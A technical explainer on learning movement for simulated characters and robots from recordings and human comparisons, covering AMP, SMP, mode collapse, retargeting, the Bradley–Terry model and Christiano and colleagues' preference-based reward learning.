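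The character also combined movements in tasks with more varied recordings. Given clips of running, leaping and rolling, it leapt over gaps and rolled under low obstacles, although this was its weakest result, with a return of 0.27. With some clips of people getting up from the floor, it could recover from a fall. When it fell forwards, it tucked into a roll to get up faster, which no actor had done in the clips.

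Doing two things at the same time was harder than doing them in turn, because then even a single pose has no match in the recordings. Peng and colleagues asked the character to walk in a given direction while raising its hand to a given height. They gave it clips of walking and clips of waving, but none of both together:

| Recordings | Return for walking | Return for waving |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
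| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With both sets of clips, the policy did fairly well at both tasks, better than the formula 1 − q² would suggest for poses that nobody recorded. A network gives similar scores to similar inputs, and the legs move much the same way whether or not a walker is waving. But the movement could look unnatural, especially when the hand had to reach high.

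These returns measure performance on the task, not how the movement looks. The evidence for that is mostly the videos and the researchers' own opinion of them. They compared AMP with characters trained without recordings, and with an older approach that first trains a low-level controller to track the clips and then trains a second policy to give it commands. In their view, both methods that used recordings produced far more lifelike movement than the one that didn't. After 300 million steps of preparation, the older approach learned new tasks faster than AMP, but its second policy sometimes gave commands that were absent from the low-level controller's training, and the character then moved unnaturally. AMP achieved similar task scores with fewer such faults.

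### How much weight to give the recordings

Equal weights for task and style worked for every task in the 2021 experiments. Engineers who now use AMP for robots adjust the balance for reasons that fit the derivation. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the task a weight of 0.9 and style a weight of 0.1 for a robot that has to walk at a commanded speed, and it restricts the recordings to 127 walking clips.

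*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches the style reward off for some gaits. The reward makes training faster and movement smoother when the recordings are close to what the robot should do. But it hinders a robot that has to run faster or jump higher than the actors did, because movements outside the recordings earn little or no reward.

The mixture of clips also matters, because the gait changes that appeared by themselves in 2021 do not always appear. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a project on humanoid robots crossing rough terrain, training on walking and running together produced a fast walk with long strides instead of a run, so the engineers trained the two gaits separately. They also gave the discriminator short sequences of states rather than pairs, to capture more of how the movement develops over time. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026),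 which trains a robot to dodge balls, sorts 90 clips of people dodging into four directions and trains a discriminator for each. The program then picks the discriminator for the direction in which the robot needs to escape.

This brings back some of the sorting that AMP was meant to avoid, though it is still much less work than choosing which clip a robot should follow at every moment. The phrase "unsorted recordings" fits the original experiments better than some current practice.

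### Copying a single clip

AMP can also learn from one clip with no task at all, which allows a direct comparison with DeepMimic's tracking. An ordinary pose error would be unfair here. Without a phase, an AMP character may perform the movement correctly but slightly faster or slower than the actor, and every frame would then count as wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore stretched and compressed the timing of the two movements until they lined up as well as possible, and then measured how far each joint was from its recorded position relative to the pelvis. These are some of the average errors, in centimetres:

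| Movement | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Crawl | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Spinkick | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Backflip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Frontflip | 27.8 | 42.5 |
| Spin | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Sideflip | 19.1 | 12.4 |

Tracking matched the clip more closely for 18 of the 20 movements, which included some by a simulated dog and a simulated Tyrannosaurus. The closer match is unsurprising, because tracking is trained to match the clip's pose at each moment. Tracking also learned faster.

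AMP did better on the spin and the sideflip. The difference for the spin is small compared with the variation between tracking's three training runs, so it may be due to chance. The difference for the sideflip looks more reliable, although tracking's average error of 19 centimetres suggests that tracking did badly rather than that AMP did especially well.

Peng and colleagues called the overall quality comparable, which seems fair for most of the movements. AMP's errors are larger than tracking's, but for a walk the difference is about a centimetre, and AMP needed no hand-written rule for closeness. The description isn't fair for the frontflip, where the AMP character never flipped and instead shuffled forwards to avoid falling over. In his later guide to these methods, Peng warns that AMP is more likely than tracking to produce such substitutes when the movement is fast and difficult. Tracking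 benefits from ending an attempt when the pose strays too far from the clip, but this isn't possible with AMP because it doesn't specify which pose the character should be in at any given moment.

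## Where does learning from examples go wrong?

The character shuffled forwards instead of doing a frontflip because shuffling was an easier way to earn style reward. Failures like this are common when a policy learns from recordings. Some come from the discriminator, which several research groups replaced in 2025 and 2026. Others come from the recordings, and better scoring of movement does not prevent those failures.

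### Settling for an easier movement

Reinforcement learning mostly improves a policy through small changes. The first clumsy flips earn less reward than shuffling, so the policy never learns to flip well. Researchers call this getting stuck in a local optimum. DeepMimic's first attempts at a backflip likewise earned less than staying on the ground.

A discriminator can make this worse. When the policy's movement is very different from the recordings, the discriminator can become too accurate to guide it, as the previous section explained. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, tested AMP under these conditions by training a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on about seven seconds of recorded walking, with no task reward. The robot learned to walk at 0.48 metres per second when each attempt began in a pose from the recording. When attempts began in its default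 standing pose instead, it neither fell nor walked in 1,024 test attempts, and its leg joints moved only about 3 per cent as far as in the recording.

The researchers used optimal transport to give the policy a direction to improve in. This method pairs pieces of the policy's movement with pieces of the recording so that the total distance between them is small. But a policy rewarded for getting close to the average of the recorded pieces that matched its current movement stood still. If one matching piece has the left leg forward and another has the right leg forward, their average has both legs near the middle. Averaging removed nearly 90 per cent of the speed of the leg joints, but the averaged body still moved forward at about 0.85 metres per second, so the target was a robot gliding along with its legs almost still.

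Zou and colleagues had more success with a network that learns to score movement. They draw a straight line from each piece of the policy's movement to its recorded partner, pick points along the line, and train the network to give higher scores to points nearer the recorded movement. These points include movements that the policy has not made yet, so the score can guide the policy towards them. After every batch of attempts, they match the movements again and update the network.

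The robot now walked at 0.34 metres per second when it started from the default pose, and its leg joints moved about 75 per cent as far as in the recording. It fell in 129 of the 1,024 attempts. Without the points along the lines, it walked at 0.15 metres per second and fell 243 times. When it started from recorded poses, it walked at 0.73 metres per second and never fell.

These results come from one recording and one training run per method, so they are weak evidence about how large the difference is. The runs also lasted only 50 million steps. After 30 million, the new method had hardly produced any forward movement either, so AMP might have started to walk with more training. Engineers also normally start attempts in recorded poses, which avoids much of the problem.

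### Missing measurements and unstable scores

The discriminator can only respond to the measurements it receives. When Peng and colleagues removed the joint speeds from AMP's inputs, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground learned to hold a fixed pose there. The discriminator could in principle still calculate the speeds, because it received two successive poses. But a joint that turns at 2 radians per second moves less than 4 degrees in a thirtieth of a second, and the network has to detect that small change among much larger differences between poses. Presumably the fixed pose looked enough like a moment from the middle of a roll to get a good score from the discriminator.

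An omission like this may become obvious only when a person watches the result. Mu and colleagues' 2025 method, SMP, also leaves out the joint speeds, but its network receives ten successive frames instead of two, which should make a motionless character much easier to detect.

Without the gradient penalty, the policy's performance rose and fell sharply during training, it learned many movements more slowly, and the finished characters had visible faults.

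Even with the penalty, the discriminator has to keep training alongside the policy. Mu and colleagues trained a character and a discriminator together, then froze the discriminator and used it to train a new character on the same task. In the "aeroplane" style, which means moving with the arms spread, the new character reached its targets as well as before, with a task return of 0.871 compared with 0.867. But a separate network trained to recognise styles never recognised its movement as aeroplane style. Over 12 styles, that network recognised the right style 21 per cent of the time when the discriminator was frozen and 96 per cent of the time when it kept training.

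The frozen discriminator's scores still reflected the first character's faults, so the second character's policy could learn movements that looked unnatural but scored well. This is over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the real quality falls.

### Replacing the discriminator with a fixed model

SMP does use a frozen network as its reward, namely the noise-predicting network from the previous section. During the character's training, the program takes the last ten frames of its movement, x, and adds random noise ε:

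noisy movement = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. If ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise, the style reward is

exp(−w × average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖² over three noise levels)

where w is a fixed weight. The program also divides the error at each noise level by its running average, so that no level dominates.

To predict the noise, the network in effect has to guess the clean movement. If we call this guess x̂, rearranging the first formula gives

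‖ε̂ − ε‖² = a/(1 − a) × ‖x − x̂‖²

The reward falls as the character's movement gets further from the network's cleaned-up version of it. This resembles DeepMimic's tracking reward, except that the network supplies the target movement. If the character walks with a trembling hand and the recordings contain no trembling, the network will tend to remove the tremble as noise, and the resulting difference lowers the reward.

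With a little noise, the error reveals small faults such as jitter, but the network's guesses are unreliable for movement that is very unlike the recordings. Heavy noise hides whatever is unusual about the movement, so the guesses stay reliable but reveal little about fine detail. Mu and colleagues therefore always average over the same three noise levels. When they used one randomly chosen level at each step instead, policies for the backflip tended to stand still or fall backwards, and the average position error rose from 7 to 20 centimetres. Replacing the discriminator had not removed the local optimum, and the policies needed a steadier reward to get past it.

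With all these devices, SMP matched AMP. Over six single clips, both had an average position error of 4.6 centimetres, compared with 24.6 for a frozen discriminator. Over the 12 styles, both got the style right 96 per cent of the time, but SMP did worse on skipping (65 per cent to AMP's 99) and better on walking with the hands between the legs (98 per cent to AMP's 69). These percentages come from the style-recognition network, so they don't measure whether people would find the movement natural. SMP was slower to train than AMP. A high-knees walk took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 with AMP, partly because SMP's network covers 100 styles.

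Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* that a single style score gives the policy no information about which part of the body is wrong. They trained a network on recorded human walking to generate the robot's next pose from its current pose and a commanded speed. They then froze the network and rewarded the policy for matching the network's joint angles and body positions. They report more natural walking than with earlier methods, in simulation and on a real robot.

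This is also tracking, but the network generates the clip as the robot moves. It gives detailed feedback, and nobody has to choose a clip for each moment. However, the designer still has to write a rule for measuring how closely the robot matches the clip, and Zhang and colleagues also added terms to discourage undesirable behaviour.

### Repeating a few behaviours

AMP is prone to mode collapse when the recordings are varied. The policy imitates only a few of the recorded behaviours and ignores others, including some that might suit the task better. This seems to conflict with the calculation in the previous section, in which the policy earned the most style reward by matching the recordings' mixture exactly. But the same calculation shows how little it can cost to leave something out. Suppose a policy omits a share p of the recorded movement and reproduces the rest in the right proportions.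 Against an ideal discriminator, its average style reward is

1 − 1/(2 − p)²

This reward is 0.750 when the policy omits nothing, 0.747 when it omits a behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the recordings, and 0.723 when it omits one that makes up 10 per cent. A small gain in task reward easily outweighs either loss. Omitting half the recordings lowers the reward much further, to 0.556. Even then, the policy can recover the loss only if it happens to try the missing behaviours, and a policy that tries small variations on a run is unlikely to produce a cartwheel.

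Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, measured how much the mix of examples matters. Their character had to reach targets at different distances and in different directions, so it needed to walk, run and turn. They added copies of the walking clips to the collection and changed nothing else. With 20 copies of each, AMP's task return fell 11.5 per cent, from 408 to 361, and with 100 copies it stayed at 361. The drop is fairly modest for a collection that had become overwhelmingly walking, probably because the task reward kept the character running when it had to. Still, the collection had lost no movements, and the character did worse only because walking had become more common.

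Replacing the discriminator does not prevent mode collapse. In AMP, the reward for a movement falls as the policy overuses it, which at least pushes the policy towards variety. SMP scores a movement the same however often the policy makes it, so a character that has found one high-scoring movement can repeat it indefinitely. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can settle on a few skills and that this gets worse with large collections. They suggest more detailed labels that specify which skill to use. Their 100 styles already work this way, since the designer picks a style label before training.

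Another option is to put the variety in the controller instead of the reward. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) describes a controller that takes a point on a sphere as its command, with different points producing different movements. It learns these movements from an expert controller, and random points still produce stable movement. With a large collection of combat recordings, characters learned to fight each other in a human-like way from a very simple reward. The researchers say the method reduces mode collapse, but the task still determines which movements a character uses.

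### Recordings that don't suit the task

A collection may not contain the movement that a task needs. In one test, Mu and colleagues used only recordings of people running and gave the character three tasks. In the steering task, it had to travel in one direction while facing another. In the dodging task, a ball came at it at 20 to 25 metres per second, which left less than half a second to get out of the way. These are the task returns, on a scale from 0 to 1:

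| Task | No recordings | AMP | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a target | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

In the steering task, AMP did much worse than a policy trained with no recordings. The researchers suspect that AMP's adversarial training becomes unstable when a task requires movement far from the examples. In the same task, the SMP character learned to jog backwards and step sideways, and in the dodging task it learned jumps that were not in the recordings.

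But the advantage may depend heavily on the set-up. Mo and colleagues compared the two methods using a different collection of walking and running clips. For dodging, the large gap almost disappeared, with returns of 424 for AMP and 447 for SMP on a different scale. AMP did slightly better at reaching a target, while SMP again did much better at steering.

If the recordings aren't useful for a movement, engineers can also drop the style reward for it, as the *Multi-Gait Learning* project did for some of its robot's gaits. How those gaits look then depends on hand-written reward terms again.

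A style reward also can't replace a useful task reward. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied its own version of SMP to a robot arm with tasks such as lifting a banana or putting a strawberry in a bowl. The task reward was zero until the arm succeeded. SMP opened a drawer in 99.9 per cent of attempts, but succeeded in about 2 per cent or fewer on the other seven tasks. This was a harsh test, because Mu and colleagues had used task rewards that rise as the character gets closer to its goal, and because this version scored sequences of commands instead of body movement. But it shows that an arm can earn reward for familiar movements without completing its task.

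Xu and colleagues instead used the trained network to generate the arm's actions directly, and used reinforcement learning only to choose the random noise each action starts from. This keeps the arm close to movements that have some chance of working. The arm lifted the banana almost every time and got the strawberry into the bowl in 52 per cent of attempts.

The demonstrations, which came from simple programs, still limited what reinforcement learning could achieve. In one experiment, they showed bananas only on the left half of the table. A policy that copied them succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts across the whole table. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77 per cent, compared with about 100 per cent when the demonstrations covered both halves.

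### A body unlike the performer's

A recording can suit the task and still be impossible for the robot's body to follow exactly. If the recorded feet pass slightly through the floor, for example, the discriminator can tell the recordings from the robot's movement by that detail alone, which has nothing to do with style.

Engineers usually adapt the recordings first, a step called retargeting. For each clip, Zhang and colleagues search for the robot movement that minimises the sum of three costs:

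- the difference in the directions of the upper arms, forearms, thighs and shins
- the height and speed of any foot that should be resting on the ground
- sudden changes in joint speed

Each penalty has a weight, so a person again has to decide what counts as the same movement on a different body. Suppose the actor touches her chin. If a robot with shorter forearms copies the directions of her limbs, its hand may stop short of its face. If it copies the position of her hand, its elbow has to bend differently. The right version depends on whether the touch or the shape of the arm matters, which the recording doesn't show.

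The robot may also have less information than the simulated character. When Mu and colleagues moved SMP to a real G1, the policy could use only 67 measurements from the robot's own sensors. The reward network still received the full movement, because training took place in simulation. They also varied the simulated robot's mass and friction during training so that the policy would tolerate differences from the real one. The real robot walked, recovered from pushes and did a spinkick, but varying the simulation doesn't determine which features of a person's movement a robot should keep.

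### Which parts of an example matter?

The chin example is one case of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which is that many different rewards explain an expert's behaviour equally well. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything. All behaviour is then optimal, including the expert's, so the reward explains the expert's behaviour but is uninformative.

More realistic rewards can also be impossible to tell apart using examples alone. The zombie in the *AMP* experiments learned to move from a single 18-second clip of one actor. A reward for shambling and a reward for shambling slowly both fit that clip. If every recorded zombie is slow, more recordings won't show whether a zombie may hurry. Peng and colleagues settled the question themselves by fixing the zombie's target speed at 1 metre per second.

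AMP copies every feature that the discriminator receives, so it doesn't need to choose between such explanations. That works if everything in the recordings is worth copying. SMP has the same limitation. Mu and colleagues used it to combine the aeroplane style with high knees, producing a character that spreads its arms and lifts its knees as it runs to its targets. But they had to specify that the arms should come from the aeroplane recordings and the legs from the high-knees recordings, because the recordings contained whole bodies, with no indication of which half made them look like an aeroplane.

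Mo and colleagues tackled part of this problem by learning which recordings are relevant at each moment. A walking clip may be perfectly natural but unhelpful when the target is far away. Their method calculates a relevance R, between −1 and 1, for each pairing of a situation with a recorded movement, and gives the movement the weight

exp(αR) / (average of exp(αR) over the recordings)

where α controls how strongly the weights differ. If α is 2, a clip with a relevance of 0.5 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a relevance of 0. The method learns R mainly from moments when the policy did better than expected, and a second training term keeps it tied to the recordings. The weights then train a small network that adjusts the style score to the situation.

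Early in training, walking clips had high weights everywhere. By the end, nearby targets favoured walking and distant ones favoured fast running, although nobody had labelled the clips. These are the task returns before and after the researchers added relevance to each method:

| Task | AMP | AMP with relevance | SMP | SMP with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 408 | 467 | 376 | 437 |
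| Steering | 299 | 480 | 496 | 512 |
| Following a path | 184 | 302 | 252 | 268 |
| Dodging a ball | 424 | 458 | 447 | 471 |
| Dribbling a ball | 319 | 456 | 458 | 466 |

The gains are large for AMP and mostly small for SMP. The method also made AMP much less sensitive to extra copies of the walking clips. With 100 copies of each, the return fell by only 2.8 per cent. Relevance may not explain the whole gain, though. With randomly shuffled weights, the dribbling policy still reached a competitive return, but more slowly, so the additional network probably helps by itself. Shuffling made the dodging results much less reliable.

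The information about relevance comes from the policy's success at the task. That success can show that running is useful when a target is far away, but not which features of a run make it look natural. Mo and colleagues did not directly test how the movement looked. Task success also can't show whether the zombie's speed matters to its style, because a fast zombie may still reach its target. Someone who watches a slow zombie and a fast one can say whether both still look like zombies.

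## How do comparisons between two clips become a reward?

A policy's training may run to tens of millions of steps, too many for people to watch and judge. Researchers therefore collect a modest number of comparisons and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then supplies the reward for every step.

### Smoke, robot swarms and simulated experts

*A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) is an early example of using preferences in computer graphics. It describes a tool for animating smoke with a program whose 12 settings were hard to adjust, even for its developers. The tool showed the user four animations at a time and recorded which ones the user preferred. It used these preferences to estimate how much the user would like any other combination of settings. It then chose four new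 animations, favouring settings whose estimates were high or uncertain.

The researchers also asked novices to adjust the 12 settings by hand to match a target animation. The novices became so frustrated that the researchers stopped the experiment. Non-experts with both the gallery and the manual controls finished after about 19 animations on average and came nearly as close to the target as an expert using only the manual controls.

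The smoke tool only had to find 12 numbers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, used preferences to train policies for robots, with swarms of small robots in mind. A person may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, so they can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its behaviour. But they can still tell whether the latest attempt was better than earlier ones.

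In a method by Akrour and colleagues, a robot makes an attempt, an expert ranks it against previous attempts, and a program fits a score to the rankings. The score depends on how much time the robot spends in each kind of situation, as measured by its sensors and motors. The robot then searches for behaviour that scores well and differs from what it has already tried. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 attempts on average, compared with 140 when the search used the rankings without a fitted score.

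A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) also chose each new attempt for what the expert's answer would reveal. On two small problems, getting a car up a mountain and setting the doses of a cancer drug, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration, needed only 7 rounds for the car and 2 for the drug.

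In all these robot and drug experiments, a short program gave the rankings instead of an expert, for example by ranking an attempt higher if it got closer to the goal. The results therefore show that a few dozen rankings can contain enough information to train a simple policy, but not that people would rank as consistently.

### Acting, judging and fitting at the same time

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used much harder tasks and had real people compare clips of one to two seconds instead of whole attempts. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

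Three processes run at once:

1. The policy controls the simulated robot. The reward model gives each step a number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total. The simulator provides no reward of its own.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour and sends them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.

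At first, the person has to choose between two clips of the policy moving at random. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from this stage. The researchers collected the rest at a falling rate, which had halved after two million steps. This schedule gave the reward model data early on and still let the person judge new kinds of movement that appeared later. The results were poor when the researchers collected every answer at the start.

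The program also chose which pairs to show, to make better use of the person's time. It trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and used the average of their outputs as the reward. It showed the person about one in ten of the pairs it considered, choosing those on which the three models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation to choosing the most informative pairs. In some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

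### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model gives a number for each step, but the person judges a whole clip. The program therefore adds up the numbers for each clip. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the totals are equal, P is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as the first clip's lead grows. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, half of which will be right by luck. The prediction becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05:

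| S₁ − S₂ | Basic formula | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the comparisons:

loss = −μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P)

Here P is the prediction, including the allowance for random answers. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are one half. The program discards pairs that the person couldn't judge.

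Suppose the first clip's total is higher by 2, so the predicted chance that the person will choose it is 84 per cent. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is 0.17. If the person chooses the second, the loss is 1.85, and the program adjusts the reward model much more strongly, raising the second clip's total and lowering the first's. The allowance for random answers matters most when the totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person chooses the lower-scoring clip, the loss is 10 under the basic formula but only 3 with the allowance, so a single accidental choice distorts the reward model less.

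The comparisons don't show which moment in a clip led a person to choose one clip over the other. But if the robot stumbles in many of the losing clips, and those clips have little else in common, giving stumbles a low reward accounts for all those choices.

The formula is much older than reinforcement learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each player has a strength, and a player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 in three games out of four. Here, the clips are the players, and each clip's strength is exp(S).

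One way to derive the formula is to assume that odds multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The logarithms of the odds then add, so each clip must have a single number, and the log odds between two clips must be the difference between their numbers. Brochu and colleagues used a different formula, which assumes that each judgment contains a bell-shaped random error, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two formulas usually give very similar results.

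A real judge might prefer clip A to B because it is smoother, B to C because it is faster, and C to A because the posture is better. No single number per clip can represent those preferences. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods of this kind, points out that the formula assumes the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and that systematic human biases could lead to poor estimates.

Even so, a reward model avoids one weakness of AMP's discriminator, which could reward limping just because the recordings contained some. If a person consistently prefers ordinary steps, the reward model learns to score limping lower, however common it is.

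### Why only differences in reward count

Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises the total for each 60-step clip by 300. The difference between the two totals stays the same, and so does every prediction. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore show how much more or less one movement is worth than another, but not whether a given movement is worth −1 or 4 per step. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards so that their average was zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread.

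The shift would matter if an attempt could end early. If every step earned a positive reward, the robot would gain by staying upright as long as possible, and if every step earned a negative one, it might gain by falling at once. The researchers removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because ending an attempt when the robot falls reveals part of the goal. When all attempts have the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward changes every total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

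The size of a difference between two clips has to come from how often the judge's answers vary. For example, a judge who never makes a mistake always prefers a smooth walk to a slightly stiff one, and the stiff walk to a fall. These answers rank the three clips, but they don't show whether the stiff walk is nearly as good as the smooth one or nearly as bad as the fall.

A judge might prefer the smooth walk to the stiff one 60 per cent of the time, and the stiff one to the fall 99 per cent of the time. The basic formula then makes the smooth walk worth about 0.4 more than the stiff walk, and the fall about 4.6 less than the stiff walk. If walking smoothly carries a 10 per cent risk of falling, the stiff walk is slightly better, but at a 5 per cent risk the smooth walk is better.

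*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with unlimited comparisons, a judge whose mistakes follow the formula reveals more about the reward than one who makes no mistakes. Such comparisons can even determine the level of the reward if they include clips of different lengths. But this depends on mistakes being more common when two clips are close in value. If people mostly make mistakes because they are tired or distracted, the fitted rewards will have the wrong sizes even if they put the clips in the right order.

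### Learning rewards that the researchers already knew

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight standard simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pole. Each task already had a reward formula, which they hid from the policy during training and used only to measure the result. Contractors who didn't know how the method worked judged the clips in six of the tasks, and a researcher judged them in the other two.

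People were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", and they also had a short guide for each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied on that, the one in which the centre was higher. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the real reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. The researchers also tried synthetic labels, which came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task.

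Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the real reward, which is surprising because the labels contained nothing that wasn't in the real reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model also rewards movements that usually lead to reward, which helps the policy learn sooner. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that differences in reward scale or training settings may have contributed.

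Human answers trained Ant, a four-legged robot, significantly better than synthetic answers did. The contractors' guide told them to look first for a robot standing upright, and to prefer the faster one only if both or neither were upright. The real reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The improvement therefore seems to have come from a better written instruction rather than from something the contractors knew but couldn't express. The result for human answers also comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic results are averages of five.

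These tasks mainly test whether comparisons can convey a rule that someone has already written down. They are weaker evidence about tacit standards, because the guides gave the contractors most of the rule. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for large torques from the rewards, because a viewer can't see torque. Comparisons won't discourage a movement that wastes energy without looking wrong.

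The results were more mixed for seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game's score with the same algorithm. In Qbert, the policy trained on comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

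### Clips or single frames

Christiano and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with comparisons between single frames instead of clips. Performance was much worse, and they estimated that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons.

Clips probably worked better than single frames because each comparison of two 1.5-second clips covers 15 to 60 steps per clip, which gives the reward model information about many more situations. Human perception is a less likely explanation. People recognise nothing in a single frame of Johansson's moving dots, but the 700 labels in this experiment were synthetic, and the program that produced them knew the exact reward for each frame.

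Human perception affected the choice of clip length. People needed a while to work out what was going on in very short clips, so shortening them further hardly saved any time. For longer clips, the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the length. Each longer clip also gave more information, but less per frame. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest length at which people spent most of their time judging the movement.

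### Comparisons or scores

A person could also give each clip a mark out of ten. Brochu and colleagues give several reasons to avoid this. Different people use the scale differently, one person's scale drifts over time, and the first few examples can influence all the later marks. In one of their experiments, people tried to find a target smoke animation by changing four settings through different kinds of feedback:

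| Feedback | Animations viewed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 14 | 0.36 |
| Choosing among four | 25 | 0.22 |
| Scoring one at a time | 28 | 0.31 |

Brochu and colleagues concluded that asking people for scores was worse for both accuracy and effort. This is true compared with the gallery of four. But people who gave scores ended up slightly closer to the target than those who chose between two animations, though they had to view twice as many. The errors also varied so much between sessions that the differences in accuracy may not be meaningful.

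Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, which was their main reason for using comparisons. However, their experiment testing scores against comparisons used a program instead of people. For scores, the program gave the exact total reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice between two clips. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

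The researchers say this is because rewards in the robot tasks vary greatly in size. Suppose a clumsy clip has a total reward of 5 and a skilled one a total of 500. A 10 per cent error on the skilled clip adds 2,500 to the squared error, while a 100 per cent error on the clumsy clip adds only 25. The reward model then learns little about clumsy movements, which the policy produces early in training. The researchers had limited the size of the rewards in the Atari games, so this problem didn't arise there.

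The experiment therefore counts against one way of fitting scores more than against scores themselves. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask people to rate one clip at a time and fit the ratings as categories, which avoids predicting exact totals. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the popularity of comparisons rests on an assumption that they are easier. Graded comparisons, which allow more answers than a choice of one clip or the other, are an option in between, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites evidence that they work better than strict two-way choices.

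### Behaviour that nobody can demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues' main argument for comparisons is that people can recognise behaviour they can't demonstrate. No actor can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, and few people could steer a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar shape well enough to produce a useful recording. Akrour and colleagues made much the same argument in 2011, adding that a robot can always perform its own attempts but may not be physically able to copy a teacher's movements. Comparisons therefore need no retargeting.

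A reward model also saves human time. A person could in principle reward the robot directly while it practises, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience. With a reward model, people judged less than 1 per cent of that experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this approach as separating learning the goal from learning how to achieve it.

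To test the argument, the researchers chose three behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper learned from less than an hour of human judging to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, where players normally earn points by overtaking, the policy learned to stay level with other cars much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this.

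For these behaviours, the researchers did the judging themselves and assessed the results by watching them. This evidence is less objective than the evidence from the eight robot tasks, but the behaviours had no written standard and so no ready-made score.

They did have one written rule for comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it by hand. For each step, the reward was

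backward rotation speed × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

where joint power is each motor's command multiplied by the speed of its joint, added up over the joints. Hopper learned to flip with this reward too, but the researchers found the result much less elegant. The formula rewards turning over backwards, especially high in the air, but has no term for a clean landing or for how the leg should fold.

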